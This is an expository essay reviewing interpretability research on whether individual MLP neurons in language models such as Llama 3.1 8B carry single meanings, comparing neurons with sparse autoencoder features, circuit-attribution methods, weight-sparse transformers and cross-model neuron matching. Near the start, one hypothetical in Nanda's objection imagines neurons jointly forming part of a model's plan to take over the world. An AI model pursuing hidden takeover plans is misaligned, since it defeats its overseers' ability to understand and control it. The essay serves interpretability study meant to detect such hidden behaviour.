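Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's standard for a single meaning is too loose. Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and he told readers the essay was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as IBTimes UK reports. Cammarata's answer in the essay is that when a neuron has two or three meanings, they are grouped together because the network treats them as similar. He thinks that calling such a neuron polysemantic often describes how the observer sees those meanings.

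That answer works only if someone can measure which concepts the network treats as similar without looking at which ones share a neuron. Otherwise, any concepts that share a neuron would count as similar by definition, and no neuron could count as an arbitrary mixture.

Nanda also objects that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Cammarata replies that each explanation constrains the others, as in a jigsaw puzzle, so a complete map may be easier to make than a map of only the parts that matter for safety. This is a good reason to expect faster progress, but a map could look complete before anyone has tested every combination of neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has about 105 billion pairs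 of neurons, and some behaviour may depend on larger groups.

Understanding a model may also require knowing how its neurons form circuits, an argument that Head Topics credits to Nanda and other coverage credits to the researcher Jacob Hilton. Cammarata largely agrees. He used to think of neurons as nouns, but in a passage quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he writes, "Now I think of them more as control flow." On this view, the important thing about a neuron is which signals it lets through and which it blocks. Claims about control flow need evidence from circuits, not just a percentage of poles with one job. Arora and colleagues had already found that circuits built from MLP neurons can be as small as those built from learned features.

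Chris Potts, a linguist at Stanford, criticized the lack of rigorous evaluation. The technical companion promised in the essay had not yet appeared at the time; Goodfire published it on 10 November 2026. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, conclude that MLP neurons are sparse, easy to describe briefly and predictable. They trace the small circuits a neuron takes part in and group them into "modes". A neuron can have one mode, mostly one, or several. This bases a neuron's meaning on the computation around it rather than on a reader's impression of the text that activates it.

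Their tests of the descriptions go beyond the simulation test used in 2023. They include detecting which inputs activate a neuron, telling its modes apart, and creating new inputs from the description. Creating new inputs can show that a description is too broad.

Tigges and colleagues also use random directions as a baseline, which is relevant to Nanda's complaint about loose standards. A random direction is an arbitrary mixture of all the neurons in a layer, so there is no reason to expect it to carry one concept. If a describer finds "one main job" for random directions nearly as often as for real neurons, the result mostly reflects the describer's ability to find themes. If the rate is much lower for random directions, neurons are better units than random mixtures, but they could still hold several unrelated concepts.

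### One output for several inputs

The companion paper comes from the same company as the essay. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) ran a test outside that company, as part of Anthropic's fellows programme. They looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output, and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

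For example, neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes the word "John" both when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks about the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the inputs would probably call the neuron polysemantic, even though it promotes the same word in both cases. The automatic description of when it activates doesn't mention "John".

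In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This is evidence against one form of superposition, in which a neuron's fixed output vector is the sum of two unrelated concepts. Such a neuron would add both concepts every time it fired, and later layers would have to filter out the wrong one. However, this rate is per case, and the rate per neuron could be different. The result also doesn't cover concepts too faint for the method to detect.

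Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This suggests how a model could store more facts than it has neurons without packing unrelated facts into the same neuron. Twenty neurons that each stand for a general property, such as being a city or being in France, have more than a million possible on-off combinations. A particular fact could depend on one such combination instead of having its own neuron, and each neuron would still be easy to describe.

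### Superposition in the residual stream

Both sides could be right about different parts of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. Her argument applies to well-trained models near full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

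She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors is probably not worthwhile. The need for compression is also much greater in the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, 458,752 neurons add their outputs to a stream of 4,096 dimensions. That is 112 output vectors per dimension, so most of them can't be perpendicular to one another. Finally, she points out that VPD, a Goodfire method for splitting a model's weights into subcomponents, finds fewer active subcomponents in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. If the blocks stored many more concepts than neurons, VPD would be expected to find more active subcomponents than neurons, unless it misses or merges many of them.

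This division helps reconcile Cammarata's claim with an apparently contradictory result. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the neurons most closely associated with a concept are consistently polysemantic. But the neurons in that paper are coordinates of the hidden state between layers, where Linsefors expects concepts to overlap. Cammarata's claim is about hidden units inside the MLP blocks.

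Their definition of polysemantic is also broad. They ranked coordinates by how strongly texts of a given category activated them, and counted a coordinate as polysemantic if it was near the top for more than one category. In GPT-2, the top 30% of coordinates for positive film reviews and the top 30% for negative ones overlapped by more than 60%, compared with the 30% expected from two random selections. Some of this overlap may come from coordinates that are large on all text, which would be near the top for both categories even if they had little to do with either.

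The more interesting result concerns the strength of the activation. For each category, a coordinate's activations follow roughly a bell curve, and the curves for different categories have different centres. Haider and colleagues therefore assign to each category a range of activations instead of a whole coordinate:

range = [μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ]

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the coordinate's activations on texts of that category. In a bell curve, this range contains almost 99% of them. To test whether the ranges matter, they tried to make models fail at one category while still recognizing the others. They selected the top 30% of coordinates in Llama 3.2 3B and 50% in GPT-2, and set them to zero either always or only when the activation fell within the target category's range.

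| Model and texts | Target category, always zero | Target category, zero in range | Other categories, always zero | Other categories, zero in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, news topics | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia topics | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |
| GPT-2, news topics | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |

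The numbers are changes in accuracy, in percentage points. Setting coordinates to zero only within a range reduced accuracy on the target category about as much as always setting them to zero, and clearly reduced it less on the other categories. It also did less harm to Llama's general ability to predict text. Always setting the coordinates for a news topic to zero raised Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia from 7.0 to 12.8, while doing so only within the range raised it to 8.0.

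Haider and colleagues describe the overlap between categories as limited, but Llama's results suggest that it is still large. If two categories' activation curves have equal spread and their centres are one standard deviation apart, the range for one category also contains 93% of the other's activations. At three standard deviations it contains 31%, and only at about five does it fall below 1%. The intervention lowers Llama's scores on the other categories by 48 to 66 points, so it can't be separating them cleanly. GPT-2's results better support the claim of limited overlap, but GPT-2 had extra training on these tasks and Llama had not.

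The texts at different activation levels don't look like arbitrary mixtures either. Coordinate 1525 in Llama is associated mostly with science and technology news. Articles with activations near the average for that category are about microprocessors, while those near the upper end include articles about subscription plans and a company on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. The coordinate could be a scale from one kind of news to another, which would fit Cammarata's idea of related meanings. But a scale can also appear along a random direction if the categories have different average positions in the residual stream.

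### A measurement that would decide between the accounts

Superposition and recursive generalization both allow a neuron to respond to several concepts, but they differ on whether those concepts are related. To decide between them, we need to measure how much more related concepts from the same neuron are than concepts from different neurons.

To test whether superposition or recursive generalization explains which meanings share a neuron, researchers would take a random sample of MLP neurons, collect text from the full range of each neuron's activations, and sort it into separate meanings. They would count each meaning once, however common it is, so that a frequent one can't hide the rest. Judges would then see pairs of meanings without knowing whether they came from one neuron or from two neurons in the same layer. Judges should find both kinds of pair related about equally often if superposition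 is the explanation, and pairs from one neuron related far more often if recursive generalization is.

The result doesn't have to be all or nothing. Let r be the share of pairs from the same neuron that judges call related, and s the share for pairs from different neurons. The share of same-neuron pairs that have a real connection is then at least about

(r − s) / (1 − s)

With r = 60% and s = 5%, this gives 58%. The true share could be higher, because judges will miss some connections, as Cammarata nearly did with the Bengali text. Judges should therefore know both what activates the neuron and what it adds to the output. Otherwise, they would probably call the password cracker and the Gospel unrelated.

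A language model could replace the judges, or researchers could compare the model's own vectors for the two meanings. Before comparing them, researchers would have to remove each vector's component along the neuron's input weights wᵢ. Any two inputs that strongly activate the neuron have this component in common, so their vectors will look somewhat similar even if the two meanings share the neuron only because of superposition.

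Training a second copy of the model from a different random starting point would provide an independent check that doesn't require judging which concepts are related. Researchers would find pairs of concepts that share a neuron in one copy and count how often the same pairs share a neuron in the other. If superposition explains the sharing, the rate should be only slightly above chance, because many groupings would work almost equally well. A much higher rate would mean that something about the concepts, or how the model uses them, makes them tend to share a neuron.

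## Neurons and learned features compared as units of explanation

Even if most neurons have one main function, some other unit might explain a model better. Since 2023 the leading candidate has been the feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that researchers train to separate overlapping concepts. Neurons did worse than SAE features in the early comparisons. In 2026, Arora and colleagues repeated one of these comparisons with a different choice of neurons and a better attribution method, and the neurons did as well as the features.

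### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes a vector x from inside the model, such as an MLP block's output at one token. It turns x into a longer list of numbers f, one for each feature, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

The function g is traditionally ReLU, which keeps a feature at zero unless x matches it well enough. Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one feature, so x̂ is a sum of these directions, weighted by f. The two b terms are constants. In the basic version, training minimizes

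loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σₖ fₖ

The first term rewards an accurate copy of x. The second penalizes feature activity, so the SAE learns to rebuild each vector from only a few features.

In the earlier example, three concepts share two neurons as arrows 120 degrees apart. Suppose an SAE has one feature for each arrow. When only concept B is present, both neurons are active, with activations (−1/2, √3/2), but the SAE sets feature B to 1 and the others to 0. If superposition is common, a dictionary with more features than the model has neurons should therefore be easier to interpret than the neurons themselves.

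In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic and Cunningham and colleagues both tried this on language models and reported that the learned features were easier to interpret than neurons. Marks and colleagues then built circuits from SAE features and found they needed far fewer features than neurons to account for a behaviour. However, the "neurons" in such circuit comparisons were usually coordinates of the MLP's output, a space with no privileged basis.

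### What the dictionary costs

An SAE's copy of x is never exact. In the example, when A and B occur together, the SAE turns on both features at half strength, so x̂ is half as long as x. The difference x − x̂ is the reconstruction error. It may contain something the model needs, but the features can't explain it because it is by definition the part of x that they don't reconstruct.

The features also depend on how the SAE was built. A small SAE might have one feature for programming, while a larger one splits it into features for Python and JavaScript, and neither size is obviously the right one. A related problem is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Suppose one feature stands for words that begin with "s" and another for the word "short". The sparsity penalty favors using one feature over two, so the "short" feature may come to include the information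 about the first letter, and the general feature then stays at zero on "short". Someone who relied on the general feature's label would wrongly conclude that the model did not represent the "s".

Researchers also have to train a new dictionary for each model, and usually for each layer. To follow a model through training, they would need a dictionary for every saved copy or a way to share one between copies. Neurons have none of these drawbacks, so they would be worth using even if they were only as good as SAE features.

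### Scoring a circuit

Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentence patterns from Marks and colleagues. Each example pairs an unfinished sentence with a version that needs the other verb form.

| Pattern | Original sentence | Verb | Other version | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | The parent | is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
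| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

For each pattern, they used 300 pairs to choose the units of the circuit and 40 other pairs to test it. The measure m is the model's raw score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. They computed it for the full model M, for the circuit C with everything outside it mean-ablated, for the model with only the circuit ablated (written C̄), and with all candidate units ablated (∅). Averaged over the test sentences, the two scores are

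faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose the full model scores the correct verb 5 points higher than the incorrect one, and 1 point higher when all the candidate units are ablated. If the difference is 4.6 with the circuit alone, the circuit's faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. If the difference is 1.4 when only the circuit is ablated, its completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.1. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, so a lower completeness score is better.

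The second score, completeness, detects backup units. If either of two neurons is enough to produce the right verb, a circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1, which shows that the circuit is missing something.

### The two changes that closed the gap

The first change, using the MLP's hidden activations as units instead of its output coordinates, made circuits about 100 times smaller. Besides the privileged basis, the distribution of attribution scores may also help explain this reduction. More hidden neurons than output coordinates had exceptionally high scores, so a few neurons could account for more of the effect. The highest-scoring neurons were also spread across the model's layers, whereas the highest-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two.

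Neurons chosen with integrated gradients still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features did. The second change was to replace integrated gradients with RelP, a method that Jafari and colleagues developed at the same time as Arora and colleagues. RelP follows gradients through a simplified copy of the model that is accurate for one particular input. Four rules define the copy:

- RMSNorm divides a vector by its size. RelP treats that size as a constant.
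- SiLU, the activation function in Llama's gate, multiplies its input z by a factor σ(z) between 0 and 1. RelP treats the factor as a constant.
- Attention takes a weighted average of vectors from different tokens. RelP treats the weights as constants.
- Where a gated neuron multiplies two numbers together, RelP halves the gradient.

The last rule prevents double counting. Suppose the two numbers are 3 and 4, so their product is 12. The gradient for the first number is 4, and multiplying it by 3 gives that number a share of 12. The second number's share is also 12, so the shares total 24. Halving the gradients reduces each share to 6, and the shares then add up to the product.

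A neuron's score is then the change in its activation between the two sentences, multiplied by its gradient in the simplified model. RelP needs one backward pass, while the researchers used ten for integrated gradients. They used the simplified model only to choose neurons, and tested every circuit in the original model.

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, similar to the number of SAE features needed. The same neuron at two tokens counts as two units, so the six tokens of "The secretaries near the cars" (five words and a start marker) give about 2.75 million candidates, of which the circuit uses roughly one in 14,000.

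The comparison favoured the SAEs in one respect, because their circuits could include the reconstruction error as a single unit carrying everything the dictionary had missed at that point. RelP helped neurons more than SAE features. It only slightly improved circuits from SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and did not improve those from SAEs trained on the residual stream. The advantage of RelP may be specific to small units, since it only tied with the best older method on average on a benchmark where the units are entire attention heads and MLP blocks.

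Arora and colleagues also removed the second sentence of each pair from the selection step, since real text rarely comes in matching pairs, and neurons still formed compact circuits. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, circuits from hidden activations came close to those from SAE features, and widening the SAEs in the 2B model made little difference.

Two hundred neurons don't fully explain agreement. Attention still runs while the other neurons are ablated, and something must carry the subject's number from "secretaries" to the last word. The connections are also much less sparse than the neurons. When the researchers kept only the strongest connections between the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they still needed about 100,000 to reach a faithfulness above 80%, an average of 100 per neuron, which is far too many to trace by hand.

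### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues used 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" as a multi-step task. An Anthropic team had studied this task in 2025 using cross-layer transcoders, networks similar to SAEs that imitate what MLP blocks compute across several layers. The team found separate features for Dallas, Texas and saying "Austin", which suggests that the model works out the state before naming its capital.

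In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, RelP selected 257 neurons for the Dallas question. The researchers picked 23 of these with particularly meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups that match Anthropic's categories: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

They tested each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Suppressing the two "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states, as expected if those neurons determine which state it looks up. Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. The "state" group did not, even though its six neurons had clear descriptions and high attribution scores. Other neurons may have compensated, or the model may not need the general concept of a state once it has identified Texas.

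Changing a single neuron was sometimes enough to change the model's answer. The researchers varied the activation of L23/N8079−, the negative pole whose description mentions "is" and state capitals, from zero to twice its normal value. In most of the 50 questions, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". Huang and colleagues had found no task in GPT-2 XL where changing one neuron was enough to change the answer as predicted.

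The diagram shows only 23 of the 257 neurons, and choosing them by their descriptions makes the circuit look easier to interpret than it is. Some of the 23 also match their descriptions only loosely. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron to words that end in "un".

Addition is a better check because the researchers could look for a neuron's role without relying on the descriptions. They gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and searched for neurons whose attribution depended on the last digit of the answer. For every digit from 0 to 9, they found a neuron that separated the sums ending in that digit from the rest with an AUROC of at least 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. The same search found almost nothing for remainders after division by other numbers, except for 2 and 5, which are factors of 10. If the search tended to find patterns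 that weren't real, it should also have found neurons for remainders after division by 3 or 7.

The neuron that best identified sums ending in 1 had an AUROC of 0.999, but its automatic description was about the word "and" before lists and didn't mention the neuron's precise role in addition. A small circuit can therefore be hard to understand even when every neuron in it has a label. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably full circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they call for better descriptions and ways of grouping neurons.

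The direct comparison with SAE features covers only subject-verb agreement and measures how many units a circuit needs. The study didn't assess whether 200 neurons are easier or harder to understand than 200 SAE features. It also didn't test features learned from the hidden activations, because the SAEs were trained on the outputs of MLP and attention blocks and on the residual stream. The Dallas case doesn't show which unit is better, since Anthropic studied a different model. A fair test would use transcoders and neurons on the same model and the same questions, and have people predict the effect of changing each unit.

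### Features made from groups of neurons

A concept could also belong to a group of neurons whose members take part in other groups too. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2026), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, look for such groups with semi-nonnegative matrix factorization. They put the activations of one MLP layer into a table A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximate it by a product of two smaller tables:

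A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, and its entries show how much each neuron contributes to it. Y shows how strongly each feature is present at each token. The entries of Y can't be negative, so features can be added to the activations but never subtracted. The entries of Z can have either sign, because neuron activations can. The method also sets all but the largest entries in each column of Z to zero, which keeps each feature's group of neurons small.

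Suppose one neuron responds to every weekday, a second only to Monday and a third only to Tuesday. Their activations might be (4, 2, 0) on "Monday" and (4, 0, 2) on "Tuesday". If the factorization has two features, it can use these two lists as the columns of Z. The first neuron then belongs to both features because Monday and Tuesday are both weekdays. Multiplying a feature by the neurons' output vectors gives what the feature adds to the residual stream, and Y shows which tokens the feature came from.

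Shafran and colleagues first checked whether the features detect the concepts in their descriptions. GPT-4o-mini described each feature, then wrote five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the feature's average match with the fitting sentences and its average match with the neutral ones. More than 75% of features scored above zero, a result comparable to or better than that of public SAEs. The features also did better than SAEs trained on the same data with the same number of features.

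Any score above zero counts as a success here. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average score fell from about 3 in the first layer to about 0.5 in the last. If the logarithm is natural, these scores correspond to ratios of about 20 and 1.6, so the last layer's features barely distinguish their concepts from neutral text.

The researchers tested the effect on the output by strengthening or reversing one feature while the model continued the words "I think that". GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations from 0 to 2 for how well they expressed the concept and for fluency, and the final score combined the two. The new features beat SAE features in every layer tested. They often matched or beat difference-in-means, which averages a model's activations on texts with a concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. Difference-in-means has an advantage because it is given the concept in advance.

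However, all of these methods had weak effects in absolute terms. In one set of runs on Llama, the average combined score of the new features ranged from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in layer 23, out of a maximum of 2. Each feature's score was its best result over 14 settings, so a single fixed setting would score no higher and probably lower.

The most informative experiment examined GPT-2 Large's features for the seven days of the week. These features shared some neurons, and each also had neurons of its own. The researchers amplified the shared neurons and each day's own neurons separately and measured how the model's raw score for each day's name changed.

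| Neurons amplified | Change for their own day | Change for the other days |
|---|---|---|
| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

Amplifying the shared neurons raised the scores of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. The model therefore seems to predict a day partly by promoting all seven days and partly by suppressing the wrong ones. Tuesday's own neurons mostly suppress the wrong days, so a list of the words they promote would miss most of their effect.

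This structure gives another explanation for splitting. If an SAE has one weekday feature at one size and seven at a larger size, both could reflect real groups of neurons. Shafran and colleagues suggest that splitting need not be an artefact of how SAEs learn.

The factorization still has the drawbacks of a learned dictionary. It requires a new computation for each layer and text collection, and someone has to choose the number of features. Arora and colleagues list it among techniques without reconstruction error, but ZY only approximates A, so some activity remains unexplained. The evaluation used at most 400 features, while public SAEs have tens of thousands. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also notes that few systematic comparisons exist at large scale.

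### Training a model to have simpler neurons

All of these methods study a model as it was trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead changed the training so that each neuron could connect to only a few others. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also allowed only about a quarter of the units to be active at a time.

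This constraint affects the residual stream as well as the MLP neurons. Rotating a mostly zero matrix fills in the zeros, so a weight-sparse model can't change coordinates freely, as an ordinary transformer can. This makes its individual residual coordinates more likely to have their own meanings.

The OpenAI researchers trained small models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a set level of performance. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same prediction loss.

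The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. In the first MLP block, one neuron responds to both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses only 9 of them, so the components may also do other things. On general code, only some units in the circuit responded to exactly one concept.

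Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict when the model would make mistakes. To decide whether a list is nested inside another, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all preceding tokens. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens only 0.02, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. When the researchers tested the complete model on long lists, it did start to close them with too few brackets. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is better evidence than a plausible label, because the circuit let the researchers predict behaviour that they had not used to find it.

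The sparse models with these simpler units need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues expect that this approach will never produce a frontier model. Keeping the sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights also remains a problem. In harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several units that also did other work.

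To apply the method to existing models, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. Both tests used a four-layer model. Each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder, so this approach brings back the translation errors that studying neurons was meant to avoid.

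Weight-sparse transformers have so few connections left that researchers can also try to explain single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models. In a dense model, the same weight can contribute differently to many circuits, so even a neuron with a clear label may have connections that are hard to explain.

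## Comparing architectures through their neurons

Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models have smaller circuits than dense models of similar ability, so the way a model is built can change what its neurons do. Researchers have also tried to learn how existing models differ by comparing their neurons. One way is to choose a concept, find the neurons that represent it in each model, and compare how many there are and which layers they are in. Another way, which doesn't require choosing a concept, is to run the same text through two models and check whether a neuron in one has a counterpart in the other that is active in the same places in the text.

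### Where each model keeps a concept

*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) compared four models from 2018 and 2019. ELMo is a recurrent network, and T-ELMo is its transformer version. BERT was trained to fill in hidden words, and XLNet to predict the words of a sentence in varying orders. BERT and XLNet are the best-matched pair because they have the same number of layers and the same width.

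Earlier studies had trained a separate probe on each layer. Durrani and colleagues combined the outputs of all of a model's layers and trained a single elastic-net probe on them, so they could rank neurons from every layer together. They then retrained the probe on the top-ranked neurons, adding 1% of the model's neurons at a time, until its accuracy was within about half a percentage point of the original probe's.

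| Task | BERT | XLNet | T-ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 9,984 | 9,984 | 7,168 | 3,072 |
| Parts of speech | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 430 (6%) | 368 (12%) |
| Semantic categories | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 716 (10%) | 307 (10%) |
| Phrase boundaries | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) | 860 (12%) | 983 (32%) |
| Detailed syntactic roles | 1,500 (15%) | 1,500 (15%) | 2,365 (33%) | 1,014 (33%) |

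BERT and XLNet needed the same number of neurons for every task, although the counts came in steps of about 100, which would hide small differences. Of the two ELMo models, the transformer needed more than twice as many neurons as the recurrent network for syntactic roles, but both needed 33% of their neurons.

The models differed more in where these neurons were. In XLNet and T-ELMo, most of the top neurons for a task were in a few layers, generally lower ones for parts of speech and higher ones for syntactic roles. In BERT, every layer had highly ranked neurons. XLNet's neurons were also more specialized. If 400 neurons cover 40 parts of speech, each part of speech has an average of 10 neurons when each neuron serves only one, and 40 when each serves four. XLNet was closer to the first pattern, and the other models to the second.

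Durrani and colleagues therefore call BERT the most distributed of the four models and XLNet the most localized. Memorization by the probe is unlikely to explain the contrast, since its selectivity for parts of speech was about 32 points in both models when it used the top 400 neurons. But another test only partly supports the contrast. They kept the lowest-ranked 20% of neurons, set the rest to zero, and measured the trained probe's accuracy. If BERT spreads information more widely, the probe should be more accurate with BERT's low-ranked neurons than with XLNet's. It was for semantic categories (59% against 25%) and phrase boundaries (67% against 47%), but it was much less accurate for parts of speech (17% against 45%) and slightly less accurate for syntactic roles.

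BERT's spread across layers could also be a side effect of the residual stream, in which one coordinate can have nearly the same activations in several neighbouring layers. The L2 part of the elastic net divides the weight among these near-copies. A concept would then seem to be stored in many layers even if only one layer had added it.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues compared BERT with the older fastText and found that fastText almost always needed fewer neurons for a grammatical attribute. Sajjad and colleagues give the numbers as two neurons for fastText and "up to 35" for BERT, but in the original paper 35 is BERT's average across languages, not its maximum.

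BERT and fastText differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any one of them. fastText's standard vectors have 300 dimensions, compared with BERT's 768, and don't depend on the rest of the sentence. It also builds each vector partly from pieces of the word, so an ending such as "-ed" affects the vector directly. Its training uses only dot products between vectors, which stay the same if all the vectors are rotated together. The coordinates are therefore largely arbitrary, and the low number probably reflects how strongly word endings affect the vectors rather than specialized neurons.

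### Looking for a counterpart

Let ρᵢⱼ be the correlation between the activations of neuron i in one model and neuron j in another, on the same words. The maximum-correlation method computes

match(i) = maxⱼ |ρᵢⱼ|

The match is 1 if some neuron in the other model always rises and falls in proportion to neuron i, or always falls in proportion as neuron i rises and rises as it falls. According to Sajjad and colleagues, Bau and colleagues used correlations of this kind in 2019 to find important neurons in translation models. They assumed that if a concept matters for a task, every model trained on the task should learn it.

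Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, applied the method to layers of ELMo, GPT, GPT-2, BERT and XLNet, and averaged the match over each layer's neurons. They also compared whole layers with several other measures, including linear CKA (centered kernel alignment):

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are the activation tables of two layers, with one row per word and one column per neuron, after subtracting each column's average. The bars ‖ ‖ stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

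Layers from different models were fairly similar by CKA, but their individual neurons matched poorly. Within one model, neurons in different layers matched well. Wu and colleagues conclude that different architectures may have similar representations but different individual neurons.

Rotation alone could produce this result. Suppose one layer has two uncorrelated neurons, a and b, with equal variance, and another model's layer has (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. CKA is 1, because rotating a layer doesn't change it, but each neuron's correlation with its best match is only 0.71. With 768 uncorrelated coordinates and a random rotation, the best correlation would typically be about 0.12. The neurons in this study are layer outputs, which for the transformers are coordinates of the residual stream, where the architecture doesn't favor any particular basis. We would therefore expect poor matches even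 if two models had learned exactly the same thing. The good matches within a model are also partly automatic, since each coordinate carries over from one layer to the next.

Wu and colleagues also used linear regression to predict each neuron from all the neurons of a layer in another model. This gave the highest similarities between models. So a neuron's information is often present in the other model, but as a combination of many neurons.

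Models in the same family were more similar to each other than to models in other families, but Wu and colleagues point out that they usually had the same training data too. Some of the similarity comes from their design, because GPT-2 and XLNet models with random weights still resembled their own family more. This check used CKA, so it doesn't show whether design affects individual neurons.

### Copies that differ only in their random start

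When a neuron in one model has no counterpart in another, the result is hard to interpret without knowing how often this happens between two training runs of the same model. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* for the hidden units of MLP blocks, which have a privileged basis. They recorded activations on 100 million tokens in five GPT-2 small models and five GPT-2 medium models. Models of the same size were trained on the same data from different random starting points.

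GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons, and the best of so many correlations will be fairly high by chance. The researchers therefore subtracted a baseline:

excess(i) = average over the other copies of (maxⱼ ρᵢⱼ − maxⱼ ρ̃ᵢⱼ)

ρ̃ᵢⱼ is the correlation with coordinate j after a random, approximate rotation of each layer in the other copy. If a neuron's best matches average 0.85 and its baseline averages 0.30, the excess is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, and acknowledge that no principle dictates this threshold.

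Only 1,253 neurons in GPT-2 medium (1.3%) were universal, compared with 1.3% in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. A neuron with a close counterpart in one copy of a model usually had one in all the others, and these counterparts tended to lie at a similar depth.

Universal neurons looked more like single-feature detectors than other neurons did. Before the activation function, their values were usually negative and occasionally very high, while most other neurons' values roughly followed a bell curve. Many responded to a single word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters had a universal neuron. Others responded to the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical form, or a topic such as medicine.

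Gurnee and colleagues take the low percentage as further evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for most of a network's behaviour. But the test is strict, and a neuron with a clear meaning can fail it. Suppose one copy has one neuron that responds to any day of the week, and another has seven neurons, one for each day. If the days are equally common and the neurons are either on or off, the best correlation is about √(1/7), or 0.38, so the first copy's neuron doesn't count as universal even though both copies represent the days perfectly.

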